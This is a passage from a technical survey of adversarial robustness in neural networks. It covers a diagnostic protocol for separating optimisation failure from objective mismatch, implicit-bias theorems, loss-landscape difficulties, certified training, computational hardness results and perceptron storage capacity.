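A weak attack could also create a false gap if the indirect route produces networks that are harder to attack but no more robust. Of the 26 methods in the benchmark by Piras and colleagues, only 9 had been tested with AutoAttack in their original papers. For four methods on CIFAR-10, including that of Ye and colleagues, the published PGD accuracies were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the benchmark's AutoAttack results for similar networks. An error of that size is comparable to Ye and colleagues' 3.6-point gain on the smallest ResNet, although it would cancel out if it affected directly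 trained and pruned networks equally.

Their MNIST result is much better supported. Ye and colleagues attacked the w = 1 network pruned from w = 8 with perturbations designed to fool larger networks. It kept at least 93.47% accuracy, compared with 92.16% under PGD on its own gradients. If masked gradients had made PGD ineffective, the perturbations from the larger networks might well have lowered accuracy further than PGD did. An attack with a different loss left accuracy at 92.33%.

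The same kind of check supports the other two comparisons. Under PGD with 1,000 steps, Goldblum and colleagues still measured a robust accuracy of 49.98% for the distilled MobileNetV2 and 46.51% for the directly trained one. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of Sehwag and colleagues' full VGG-16 from 51.9% to 48.3%, and it reduced the robust accuracy of the version with 95% of its weights removed by nearly the same amount, from 48.7% to 44.8%.

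### A protocol

1. Specify the target architecture exactly, including the width of every layer and any weights that must stay at zero. Fix the training images, the norm and the budget.
2. Train the target directly with several step sizes, types of initial weights and random seeds. Allow the best settings as much total computation as the indirect routes will use.
3. Try each indirect route. Delete any unused filters, and check that the finished network has the target shape and still gives the same outputs.
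4. Attack all the finished networks on the same unaltered training images, using the same strong attack. Where the network is small enough, prove robustness as well.
5. Record the lowest robust training error from each route, and subtract the lowest indirect value from the direct one.
6. Compare the adversarial training losses of the two networks.
7. Restart direct training from the indirect weights.

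The difference in the fifth step is a lower bound on the optimisation error if the attack has found nearly all the errors of the indirectly obtained network. Suppose the error under attack is 40% for the directly trained network and 22% for a pruned one, but a verifier proves only that the pruned network's error is at most 30%. Then only 10 of the 18 points are guaranteed. The directly trained network needs no such proof, because the errors the attack found are real.

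The comparison of losses in the sixth step distinguishes optimisation failure from objective mismatch. Cross-entropy depends on the size of the scores as well as on the decision boundary, so a robust network with small scores can have a high loss. This is likely in students distilled from uncertain teachers. One can allow for it by multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by the constant that gives the lowest adversarial loss, then attacking the network again. The rescaled network still has the target architecture and the same decision boundary.

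The restart uses the same loss, data and optimiser as direct training. Its outcome depends on how both the loss and the robust training error change.

| Adversarial training loss after the restart | Robust training error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays low | Stays low | Direct training can keep the robust weights but does not reach them from its usual starting weights |
| Falls | Rises | The loss favours less robust weights, which is an objective mismatch |
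| Rises | Rises | Large or noisy updates move training away from weights that its own loss favours |
| Falls | Falls | Better weights exist than the indirect route found, so the optimisation error is larger than the first estimate |

None of the studies above carried out this whole protocol, but some of their steps resemble a restart. When Sehwag and colleagues had only chosen which 1% of the VGG-16's weights to keep, its robust accuracy was 35.8%. Further adversarial training raised it to 41.7%. Ye and colleagues also removed filters from fully trained ResNets without the gradual penalty, and almost all of these networks fell to 10% accuracy, the level of guessing. After retraining, those with the w = 1 shape reached 36.18% to 38.05%, compared with 34.40% from random starting weights, so the pruned weights were a better starting point.

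A restart can also fail because its step size is too large. Sehwag and colleagues found that training after pruning slightly reduced the performance of a wide residual network on SVHN, and they suspected that a jump in step size between the two stages was the cause. It is therefore best to restart with the small steps from the end of a normal run, then repeat the test with the larger steps from its beginning. If the network stays robust only with small steps, the usual step-size schedule may be part of the problem. If it loses robustness even with very small steps while its loss keeps falling, the objective is more likely the cause, as with Gilmer and colleagues' quadratic network, which moved away from a perfect solution during training.

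## Changing the training method while the architecture stays fixed

Pruning, distillation and growth all use another network to reach the target architecture. An experimenter can instead keep the same architecture throughout and change the optimiser, the loss or the schedule for introducing harder perturbations. If a new method lowers robust training error, a lack of capacity did not cause the old method's extra errors. As before, comparing the two networks' losses on the old objective shows whether the old method failed to minimise that objective or the objective was a poor match for robust error.

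### Ordinary training on nearly orthogonal points

When a network can fit every training label, many different settings of its weights do so. Multiplying any of these settings by a large enough number brings the loss as close to zero as desired. The training algorithm determines which solution the weights approach, and its tendency towards particular solutions is called its implicit bias.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the bias of gradient methods can lead away from robust weights. They studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on m points in d dimensions, each of length √d and labelled +1 or −1. The points are nearly orthogonal, as random points in high dimensions are.

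A robust network of this type has one unit for each training point. For exactly orthogonal points, the unit for point x_j contributes

y_j · ReLU(2 x_j·x / d − 1)

The expression inside the ReLU is 1 at x_j and −1 at every other training point, where the unit outputs zero. A perturbation of length √d/4 changes the expression by at most 1/2, so the matching unit stays on, all the others stay off, and the label does not change.

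Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, ends up elsewhere. By a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky, once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the weights θ converges to a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point

The problem is to get a large logit margin from small weights, regardless of the distance to the decision boundary. Vardi and colleagues proved that every stationary point of this problem is a non-robust network if neither label is rare and the number of training points, m, is not too large (at most about d/3 if the points are orthogonal, where d is the input dimension). A single vector, pointing along the sum of y_i x_i and no longer than a constant times √(d/m), changes the predicted label of every training point when subtracted from the positive points and added to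 the negative ones. The result holds for any width and any starting weights from which the loss reaches zero.

Comparing two networks on 2,500 orthogonal points in 10,000 dimensions, half with each label, shows why small weights and wide margins conflict. The first network has the 2,500 units described above. The second has two units, one per class, each pointing along the sum of that class's points. Both score every point exactly +1 or −1, and the weights in the table are scaled to make ½‖θ‖² as small as possible for each design.

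| Network | ½‖θ‖² | Distance from a training point to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per class | 0.71 | 2 |
| One unit per point | about 2,500 | more than 25 |

The two-unit network needs far smaller weights because all the points of a class share one unit. But its score then depends on 2,500 directions, and an attacker can move the input a little in each of them.

At a budget of 10, T_arch is zero here and the two-unit network fails on every training point, so the whole error is in the formula's optimisation term. But training does bring the two-unit network's loss to zero, and for weights of the same total size this network has the lower loss, so the cause is objective mismatch.

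The theorem's limit on the number of points is a weakness. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same small perturbation still changed the labels of almost all the points when the dataset was much larger than the dimension. Widening the network did not change the size of the perturbation needed.

### Clustered data and robustness on new points

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to test points. Its data form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has one label and Gaussian noise around its centre, and the centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. The training set needs only about k examples, up to logarithmic factors, and may be far larger than d.

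One robust network has one unit per cluster, each switched off for points from other clusters. Changing its answer on a typical new point takes a perturbation longer than √d/8, where d is the dimension. Gradient flow leads to a network that labels almost all new points correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k), where k is the number of clusters, changes its answer on almost all of them. If k grows with d, the ratio of the first distance to the second grows without limit.

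This failure is due to objective mismatch, since the loss on clean points goes to zero, as in the orthogonal case. A lack of data doesn't explain it, because the theorem allows training sets larger than any fixed power of d, and the nearest-neighbour rule would be robust on the same data if the clusters were tight. A lack of width doesn't explain it either, because the theorem covers every width.

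*Feature Averaging* (2024) studies the same kind of data and describes the outcome as averaging, meaning that gradient descent combines the features of many clusters in one unit instead of learning them separately. It also considers more detailed supervision, such as labels that name the cluster as well as the class. With these labels, reducing the loss requires the network to distinguish clusters within the same class, which ordinary class labels do not require. If this makes a network with a hidden layer of the same size robust, the earlier failure was due to the original labels and loss rather than too few units.

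### When the bias favours robustness

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation instead. In their version of the clustered data, the K cluster centres have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal. A ReLU unit with weights w outputs ReLU(w·x). Their polynomial version outputs

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. A unit that points halfway between many clusters has a small cosine with each of them, so a larger p reduces its output.

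They compared two networks that one can write down explicitly. In the first, units point along the average direction of each class. In the second, each unit points at one cluster and p is at least 2. When the noise is small, perturbations of length about 1/√K are enough to make the first network misclassify, while the second is robust to perturbations up to about √2/2. With K = 100 clusters, these distances are 0.10 and 0.71. Any two cluster centres are √2 apart, so no classifier could be robust to perturbations larger than about 0.71 on both classes.

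The comparison of weight sizes from the orthogonal case suggests which values of p favour each network. Suppose a class has 50 clusters, and every centre needs a score of 1. With one unit per cluster, the smallest possible ½‖θ‖² is 50 for any p. With one shared unit, whose cosine with each centre is 1/√50, the smallest value is 50^(p/2). This is about 7 for p = 1 and about 354 for p = 3, so the shared unit needs a smaller weight norm with an ordinary ReLU and a larger one with a cubic ReLU. The two norms are equal at p = 2.

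Min and Vidal reached a similar conclusion by studying how units align with the data during training. They conjectured that gradient flow from small starting weights approaches the averaged network when p = 1 and the robust network when p is 3 or somewhat larger, and their experiments supported this. In 2025 they published a proof that gradient flow finds robust polynomial networks on data of this kind.

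A network with polynomial activations has a different architecture from a ReLU network, so its robustness alone does not prove that a ReLU network could be robust. Frei and colleagues constructed a robust ReLU network for similar data, which shows that this is possible. Together, the two results show that ordinary training can find robust weights for one architecture but not for another, even when such weights exist for both.

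### The choice of optimiser

The optimiser can also determine which solution training finds. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) compares plain gradient descent with adaptive methods such as Adam on a linear classifier trained with squared error. The first coordinate of each input equals the label. Two more coordinates are always 1, and each example has a few coordinates of its own that are zero for all other examples.

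Three sets of weights fit the training labels exactly. The best uses only the first coordinate and has an ℓ∞ margin of 1. Plain gradient descent finds the second, whose margin of about 0.25 stays stable as the number of training examples grows. Adaptive methods find the third, which gives equal influence to every coordinate that appeared in training and labels every new point as positive. With 100 examples of each label, its margin on the new points it labels correctly is 3/603, about 0.005, and this shrinks towards zero as examples are added.

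All three solutions have zero training loss, so neither optimiser failed on its objective. Squared error on clean inputs does not distinguish the solutions. Khoury also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that non-adaptive methods consistently produced more robust networks than adaptive ones. This advantage does not always hold in adversarial training. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on the smallest MNIST network, the only two settings in which any run escaped collapse both used Adam, an adaptive method.

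### Slow convergence to a wide margin

Even when the implicit bias points towards a robust solution, gradient descent may take very long to get close. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU units and two training points, −1 and +1, with labels of the same sign. The score is

ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

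The best decision boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient descent converges to this boundary, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

The reason is visible in the formula for the boundary:

x\* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

Late in training, each unit responds to only one of the points. The numerator then approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, so x\* can approach zero only if the denominator grows. The denominator grows like the logarithm of t, because each step is proportional to the loss, which is shrinking. If the numerator is 1, reducing x\* to 0.01 requires a denominator of 100, which would take more than 10⁴³ steps.

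Objective mismatch is a better description of this case than optimisation failure, although it looks like optimisation failure because the final solution is robust and training is slow to reach it. At this stage the loss depends only on w₁ + b₁ and b₂ − w₂. The weights (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (5, 5, −5, 5) put the boundary at 0 and (6, 4, −5, 5) put it at about 0.09, but both have exactly the same loss. Training therefore has no gradient that would move the boundary to the centre at a fixed loss.

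The practical effect may also be modest. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove a lower bound on x\* for common starting weights, but this bound never exceeds 0.04, so it guarantees only a small loss of margin. The slow rate matters most when the budget is very close to the largest possible one.

Their simulation also shows a clear optimisation failure. Only 2,368 of 10,000 runs reached a small training loss. The others started with at least one weight of the wrong sign and did not learn to classify both points, although suitable weights exist. A wider network has more chances to start with suitable units. If one suitable unit for each class were enough, and each unit had an even chance of being suitable, then a network with ten units per class would fail in about one in 500 starts, compared with about three in four in the simulation.

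### Changing the objective in linear models

Adversarial training includes the perturbation in the loss, which makes the solution depend much less on the optimiser in linear models. Khoury showed that in linear regression with squared error and an ℓ2 perturbation budget, the adversarial loss is convex and, for nearly every budget, has a single minimum that any reasonable optimiser finds. Adam and plain gradient descent then reach the same solution.

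In 2020, Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training of logistic regression with an ℓ∞ budget converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. Their proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) improves the rate of convergence. It splits the weights into a part along the robust direction, which keeps growing, and a remainder. Training approaches the robust direction as the remainder becomes small relative to the first part.

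Neither result extends to networks with hidden layers, whose adversarial loss is not convex.

### Why a larger budget makes training harder

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) studies how the perturbation budget changes the loss as a function of the weights. It identifies three difficulties: a flat region near the starting weights, gradients that change abruptly, and layers that stop responding to the input.

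A model with a single weight θ and a single input x = 1 can illustrate the first two. The score is θx, the correct label requires a negative score, and the loss is log(1 + e^(θx)). An attacker may change x by up to ε, so the worst input is 1 − ε if θ is negative and 1 + ε if θ is positive.

| Budget ε | Slope of the loss just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
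| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

Training should make θ negative. Without an attack, moving in that direction lowers the loss at a rate of 0.5. At an attack budget of 0.6 the rate is 0.2, so initial progress is slower. At 1.2 the loss rises in both directions from θ = 0, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where every input gets the same score.

Liu and colleagues proved that the same happens in every linear classifier with several classes once the budget is large enough. The constant classifier then has the lowest loss, so this is not an optimisation failure. In the example, no value of θ is robust at a budget of 1.2. The proof does not cover deeper networks, where a better solution may exist beyond the flat region.

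They found similar behaviour in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less, and robust training error fell more slowly during the first 2,000 updates.

The second difficulty comes from the worst-case input. In the table, the slope jumps at θ = 0 by exactly ε, because the worst input switches from one end of its range to the other. More generally, when two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ are close together, the gradients of the adversarial loss can differ by up to

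L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε L_θx

where L_θθ and L_θx measure how quickly the gradient of the clean loss changes with the weights and with the input. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second does not. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

At the end of training, gradients were almost zero without an attack. As the attack budget increased, the gradients grew larger and the loss curved more sharply around the final weights. Moving the weights slightly in the most curved direction made the attack find very different perturbations, as the explanation predicts.

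The final gradient can be large even when no nearby weights are much better. For example, the function |θ| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, so gradient descent with a fixed step keeps jumping back and forth across the minimum while staying close to it. If reducing the step size substantially lowers robust training error, the large steps were part of the problem.

The third difficulty, dead ReLU units, affects narrow networks most. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training input. Since small perturbations usually leave a dead unit at zero, adversarial training tends to produce more dead units. If every unit in a layer is dead, the layers before it receive no gradient, and the layers after it receive the same values for every input. From then on, training can produce only a constant classifier.

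If each filter independently had a 50% chance of dying, a layer of 2 filters would be entirely dead in a quarter of runs, but a layer of 32 in only about one run in four billion. This could explain why Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks predicted a single digit, since their first layer has only two filters. Counting the dead filters in the collapsed networks would test this. Liu and colleagues cite robust pruned networks as evidence that small architectures often contain good solutions that training at a constant budget fails to find.

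### Raising the budget gradually

If the full adversarial budget makes the loss too flat near the initial weights, training can begin with a smaller budget. Liu and colleagues increased the budget from zero to its target over the first part of training, linearly or along a cosine curve, and then kept it constant. After this warm-up, the loss, data and architecture are the same as in ordinary adversarial training, and the main difference is the weights from which training at the full budget starts.

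The table gives robust test error in per cent for single networks. The budget is 0.4 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Attack | Constant budget | Cosine warm-up | Linear warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | PGD | 8.58 | 6.64 | 6.69 |
| MNIST, LeNet | Auto-PGD | 15.18 | 14.36 | 13.91 |
| MNIST, LeNet | Square Attack | 19.58 | 16.78 | 17.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 55.00 | 53.95 | 53.46 |
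| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Auto-PGD | 57.26 | 56.16 | 55.69 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | PGD | 56.22 | 56.06 | 56.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | Auto-PGD | 58.18 | 57.83 | 57.74 |

On MNIST, the gain is 1.9 points under PGD with the cosine schedule, 0.8 under Auto-PGD and 2.8 under Square Attack. The Auto-PGD gain could be chance, because those results varied between runs by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation). The Square Attack results varied by less than half a point.

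The choice of attack also affects the measured error more than the schedule does. One LeNet setting has an error of 8.58% under PGD and 19.58% under Square Attack. Someone who tested the constant budget with PGD and the warm-up with Square Attack would wrongly conclude that warm-up doubled the error. Square Attack does not use gradients, yet it finds more than twice as many errors as PGD, which suggests that masked gradients keep PGD from finding some of them.

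For ResNet-18, the linear schedule lowered robust error by about 1.5 points under both attacks, much more than the variation between runs. VGG's robust error hardly changed, although its error on clean images fell from 28.25% to 23.56%. Warm-up therefore doesn't fix a large hidden optimisation failure in every network.

These are test errors, and Liu and colleagues do not report whether the final robust training error fell too. The ResNet-18 gain may not come from better optimisation, because a schedule that spends fewer epochs at the full budget may also lower test error by reducing robust overfitting.

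Results on MNIST are further evidence that warm-up helps optimisation. It gave good results over a wider range of learning rates, speeding up training at low rates and preventing divergence at high ones. Warming up the learning rate instead did not bring similar benefits.

Liu and colleagues also report a robust error of 48.57% for ResNet-18 with a periodic schedule. This figure comes from three saved networks that make predictions together, so it doesn't measure the robustness of a single ResNet-18. Combining networks in the same way with a constant budget already gave 48.98%.

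### Convergence proofs for very wide networks

Gao and colleagues proved a positive result for adversarial training in sufficiently wide, fully connected networks with smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. If training keeps each unit's weights close to their random starting values, then with high probability the adversarial training loss at some step is almost as low as the best robust loss available in that region.

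Gao and colleagues' proof relies on a very wide network being almost linear in its weights near their starting values, so a convex loss of its output is almost convex in the weights too. The attack can change abruptly from step to step, so the usual convergence arguments don't apply. They therefore treat the attack as an opponent who chooses a new loss function in every round, a setting where online learning theory has guarantees.

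The theorem requires much wider layers than practical networks have. The required width grows at least in proportion to the number of examples divided by the square of the permitted excess loss. For 50,000 images and a permitted excess of 0.1, this is 5 million units per layer, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The widest layers of a WRN-28-10 have 640 filters. The theorem is therefore compatible with the difficulties that Liu and colleagues found, especially in narrow networks.

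The guarantee also covers only the loss under the attack used in training, so a network trained against FGSM can fail under PGD without contradicting the theorem.

### The paradox of certified training

Certified training uses a verifier instead of an attack. At each step, the verifier computes an upper bound on the loss over all permitted perturbations, and training lowers this bound. Networks trained with loose interval bounds often reach higher certified accuracy than networks of the same architecture trained with tighter relaxations, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) examined why this happens in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*.

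Training with a tighter bound has failed at optimisation if interval training finds weights with a lower tight loss. Suppose interval training reaches an interval loss of 0.5, and training with the tighter bound reaches a tight loss of 0.8. If the tighter bound is never above the interval bound, the first network's tight loss is at most 0.5. Its weights therefore solve the second run's objective better than the weights that run found. Some relaxations are tighter on most networks but not all, so in practice one has to compute the tight loss of both networks on the same training points.

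Jovanović and colleagues attributed the problem to the shape of the loss. Tighter bounds can be discontinuous in the weights, or so sensitive to them that the gradient is unreliable. For example, when a ReLU unit's input z can lie anywhere between a negative l and a positive u, a common relaxation bounds the ReLU from below with a straight line. It uses the line 0 if u is smaller than −l and the line z otherwise, because this choice gives the tighter region. With l = −1, raising u from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the lower limit at z = −1 from 0 to −1. A tiny change in the weights can thus cause a large change in the bound. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

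If the rough loss surface is the cause, smoothing it should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Paradox of Certified Training with Gaussian Loss Smoothing*, replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over random weights nearby:

L_σ(θ) = the average of L(θ + δ), where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

One of their methods samples such weights, computes only the loss at each, and uses these losses to estimate which direction lowers the average loss. It works even where the loss has no gradient, but it needs many loss evaluations per step. A second method averages the gradients at the sampled weights and needs less computation.

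Suppose the loss is 0 for negative θ and 1 for positive θ. Its gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent cannot move θ. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed loss at θ = 0.5 is 0.84 and its slope is 0.48, so gradient descent moves θ towards the lower side. With σ = 0.1, the slope at the same point is only about 0.000015. A larger σ therefore gives a useful gradient further from the jump, but too large a σ can blur good solutions with their worse surroundings.

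Balauca and colleagues found that, with smoothing, tight relaxations could outperform established certified training methods on the same architecture in many settings. This supports the explanation of Jovanović and colleagues and shows that the earlier limit was not due to capacity. Smoothing may not always be enough, however. The first method needs many evaluations, which makes it hard to apply to large networks, and certified accuracy also depends on which networks the final verifier can handle.

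One could apply the same test to ordinary adversarial training by training with gradients averaged over nearby weights, then comparing the unsmoothed adversarial loss with that of a run without averaging.

### What to record during training

Final robust accuracy alone does not rule out most of these explanations. A few more measurements take little extra computation and can show which change to the training method is worth trying.

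| Measurement | Result that points to a training problem | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error on training points, with fixed weights and a strong attack | It stays high although another run with the same architecture gets it lower | Compare the adversarial losses of the two runs |
| Gradient norm in the first few thousand updates | It is close to zero while the loss stays near that of a constant classifier (2.30 for ten equally common classes) | Start with a smaller budget |
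| Gradient norm at the end | It remains large, and the loss moves up and down | Reduce the step size |
| Share of dead units in each layer, on clean and attacked inputs | A whole layer is dead | Change the starting weights or warm up the budget |
| Spread over random seeds | A few runs succeed and most fail | Attack the successful networks more strongly |
| Effect of longer training | Robust training error is still falling when the run ends | Continue until it levels off |

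The robustness of Madan and colleagues' networks depended on their starting weights. A wide spread across seeds like this can suggest that optimisation, rather than capacity, limited the less robust runs, because the same architecture did better from other starting weights. A narrow spread is less conclusive, since every run may meet the same optimisation obstacle.

### Robust classifiers that no efficient method finds

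Trying more training methods may fail because no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier, even though one exists and there is enough data to identify it. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) constructs tasks where this is the case.

They first proved that data are often not the bottleneck. Suppose that one of N candidate classifiers has a robust error of 1%. If the training set has about 200 ln N examples (ignoring a constant factor), testing every candidate on it and keeping the best gives a robust error of at most 2% with probability at least 2/3. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates this is roughly 140,000 examples, which is a feasible number, although testing that many candidates is not feasible.

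In their first task, the useful information lies in a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional space. The two classes are well separated in those directions, but each class has the same mean, variance and many higher moments as a Gaussian. In all other directions both classes are exactly Gaussian. As in Nakkiran's example with the extra coordinate, the label can also be read from an easy feature, but a small perturbation can erase that feature, so only a robust classifier has to find the hidden directions.

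The proof covers algorithms that learn through statistical queries. Each query returns the average of any chosen function of the input and label, with a small error. Gradient descent fits this description because its gradient is an average over examples. Bubeck and colleagues proved that learning the task robustly takes exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

The second task covers all efficient algorithms but relies on a cryptographic assumption. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced this task. A pseudo-random generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. The classifier has to separate the generator's outputs from random strings.

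A robust classifier exists because the generator's outputs are so rare. With 100-bit seeds and 1,000-bit strings, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. Fewer than one random string in 400,000 lies within 300 bits of any output, so a classifier that checks the distance to the nearest output could tolerate 150 changed bits. A classifier with a secret key to the generator can classify strings efficiently, but learning to do so from examples would amount to breaking the generator.

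If a given architecture can represent the classifier with the key, then it has robust weights, but under the assumption no efficient training method can find them. This is optimisation failure by the definitions used here, even if no practical change of method can fix it. These tasks are hard on randomly drawn data, whereas the earlier complexity results concerned worst-case datasets.

It is unknown whether classifying photographs is a task for which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. Khoury expects that most practical problems have robust classifiers that are efficient to learn, and that researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. He also cites a proof by Degwekar and colleagues that any such hard-to-learn task would yield a one-way function, a basic building block of cryptography. This makes these tasks seem special, but they could still occur naturally.

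If an efficient method finds a robust network for a task, computational hardness cannot explain why other methods fail on that task. Pruning found robust weights for the smallest MNIST network with an ordinary amount of computation, so direct training collapsed on that network for another reason, such as poor starting weights or dead layers. On CIFAR-10, no known method that trains on the standard images comes close to the lowest robust error that the data seem to allow, and computational hardness is still a possible reason.

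## Sampling weights instead of training them

Instead of training a network, an experimenter can draw weights at random from all those that fit the training data, and measure what share of them have the required margin. (CMA-Search sampled inputs to a fixed network, whereas here the data stay fixed and the weights vary.)

If 30% of the sampled solutions have the required margin but none of 100 trained networks do, robust weights are common and training avoids them, perhaps through an implicit bias. If only one solution in 10²⁰ has the margin, robust weights exist but are rare. If no solution has it, the cause is either capacity or the data. No finite sample can distinguish a share of one in 10²⁰ from zero, so it helps to start with a model for which the share can be calculated exactly.

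### Storage capacity with a margin

In 1988, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many random patterns a single-layer network can store. The network has N continuous weights w and returns the sign of w · x. Each pattern x has N random coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and a random label y of +1 or −1. The weight vector has length √N, and the network stores a pattern with margin κ if

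y (w · x) / √N ≥ κ

Dividing w by √N gives a vector of length 1, so the left side is the ℓ2 distance from a correctly classified pattern to the decision boundary. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) likewise defines κ as the smallest distance from the boundary to any example.

Gardner's method measures the fraction of all permitted weight vectors that store every pattern. As the number of patterns grows, this region shrinks until any two solutions are almost identical. The number of patterns per weight at which this happens is the storage capacity. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) gives it as an integral, which works out to

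α_c(κ) = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below κ, and φ(κ) is its density at κ. At κ = 0, Φ is 1/2 and the second term vanishes, so the capacity is 2. At κ = 1, Φ is about 0.841 and φ about 0.242, so the denominator is 2 × 0.841 + 0.242, or about 1.92, and the capacity is about 0.52. A network with 1,000 weights can therefore store about 2,000 random patterns with no margin, but only about 520 with a margin of 1.

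*Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) notes that the value of 2 also follows from a geometric argument by Cover. Flat boundaries through the origin can produce exactly half of the possible labellings of 2N points in general position.

The denominator is the average squared shortfall of a pattern when the weights ignore the data. In that case, the left side of the condition above is a standard Gaussian variable, and the shortfall is how far it is below κ, or zero if it is above. At capacity, these squared shortfalls add up to the number of weights when summed over all the patterns.

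Each pattern imposes a linear inequality on the weights, so finding weights that satisfy them all is a convex problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently whenever a solution exists. *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) reports that proofs have essentially settled the capacity formula for non-negative margins κ. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 random patterns, the largest possible margin is about 0.47. If training stops at a margin of 0.2, the training procedure is at fault, but a required margin of 0.6 exceeds the network's capacity.

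### Rare solutions can be easy to find

In the same network, robust solutions can be a very small share of all solutions. If the patterns are orthogonal and far fewer than the weights, the margins of a randomly drawn solution are almost independent, and each exceeds κ with probability 2(1 − Φ(κ)). For P patterns, the share of solutions with a margin of at least κ on every pattern is therefore about [2(1 − Φ(κ))]^P.

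| Required margin κ | 10 patterns | 30 patterns | 100 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻²¹ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁵⁰ |

With a million weights and 100 patterns, the largest possible margin is 100. Multiplying each pattern by its label and adding the results gives a weight vector that reaches this margin. But only about one in 10⁵⁰ random solutions has a margin of at least 1.

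Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the widest margin on such data, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues mentioned earlier. Training can therefore find solutions that random sampling would almost never produce, so the rarity of robust solutions does not by itself explain why training fails to find one.

### Binary weights

If every weight has to be +1 or −1, the problem is no longer convex. Each random pattern rules out about half of the 2^N weight settings, so on average none are left once there is more than one pattern per weight. The actual capacity is about 0.83 patterns per weight, according to *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024). Efficient algorithms can find solutions at some lower densities, but none are known to work close to 0.83, even though solutions typically exist up to that point. Better algorithms might still close this gap.

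Requiring a margin lowers the capacity here too. At κ = 1, each pattern rules out all but about 16% of the weight settings, so the same counting argument puts the capacity at no more than 0.38, compared with 0.52 for continuous weights.

In the symmetric version of the problem, where each score must lie between −κ and κ, the counting argument gives the exact capacity, about 1.8 patterns per weight at κ = 1. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (Gamarnik, 2022) reports that known efficient algorithms find solutions only far below capacity. It also proves that above a certain number of patterns per weight, itself well below capacity, no stable algorithm works, meaning one whose output changes only slightly when the data changes slightly.

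Algorithms seem to find solutions that differ from typical ones. *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (2021) describes almost all solutions as isolated from one another, and reports a conjecture that successful algorithms find exponentially rare solutions in large clusters. *Binary perceptron* (2021) proves that almost all solutions with a stricter margin than required belong to large clusters, though the proof relies on an assumption in the ordinary case.

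A solution with spare margin has neighbouring solutions. With 10,000 weights and pattern coordinates of +1 or −1, flipping one weight changes a pattern's margin by 0.02. If every pattern has 0.1 more margin than it needs, flipping any five weights gives another solution.

Solutions sampled uniformly may therefore be less robust than those that training finds. But the clusters do not fully explain which problems are easy, because they also exist at densities where all known algorithms fail.

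### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used the simplest possible sampler on real images:

1. Draw every weight at random between −1 and 1.
2. Run the network on all the training images.
3. If it labels them all correctly, keep it. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

The network was a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights, and each training set held 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network was large enough to fit the training images while mislabelling 10,000 test images, but the randomly drawn networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a few examples. Chiang and colleagues concluded that solutions that work on new data occupy most of the volume of weight space that fits the training data, an idea called the volume hypothesis.

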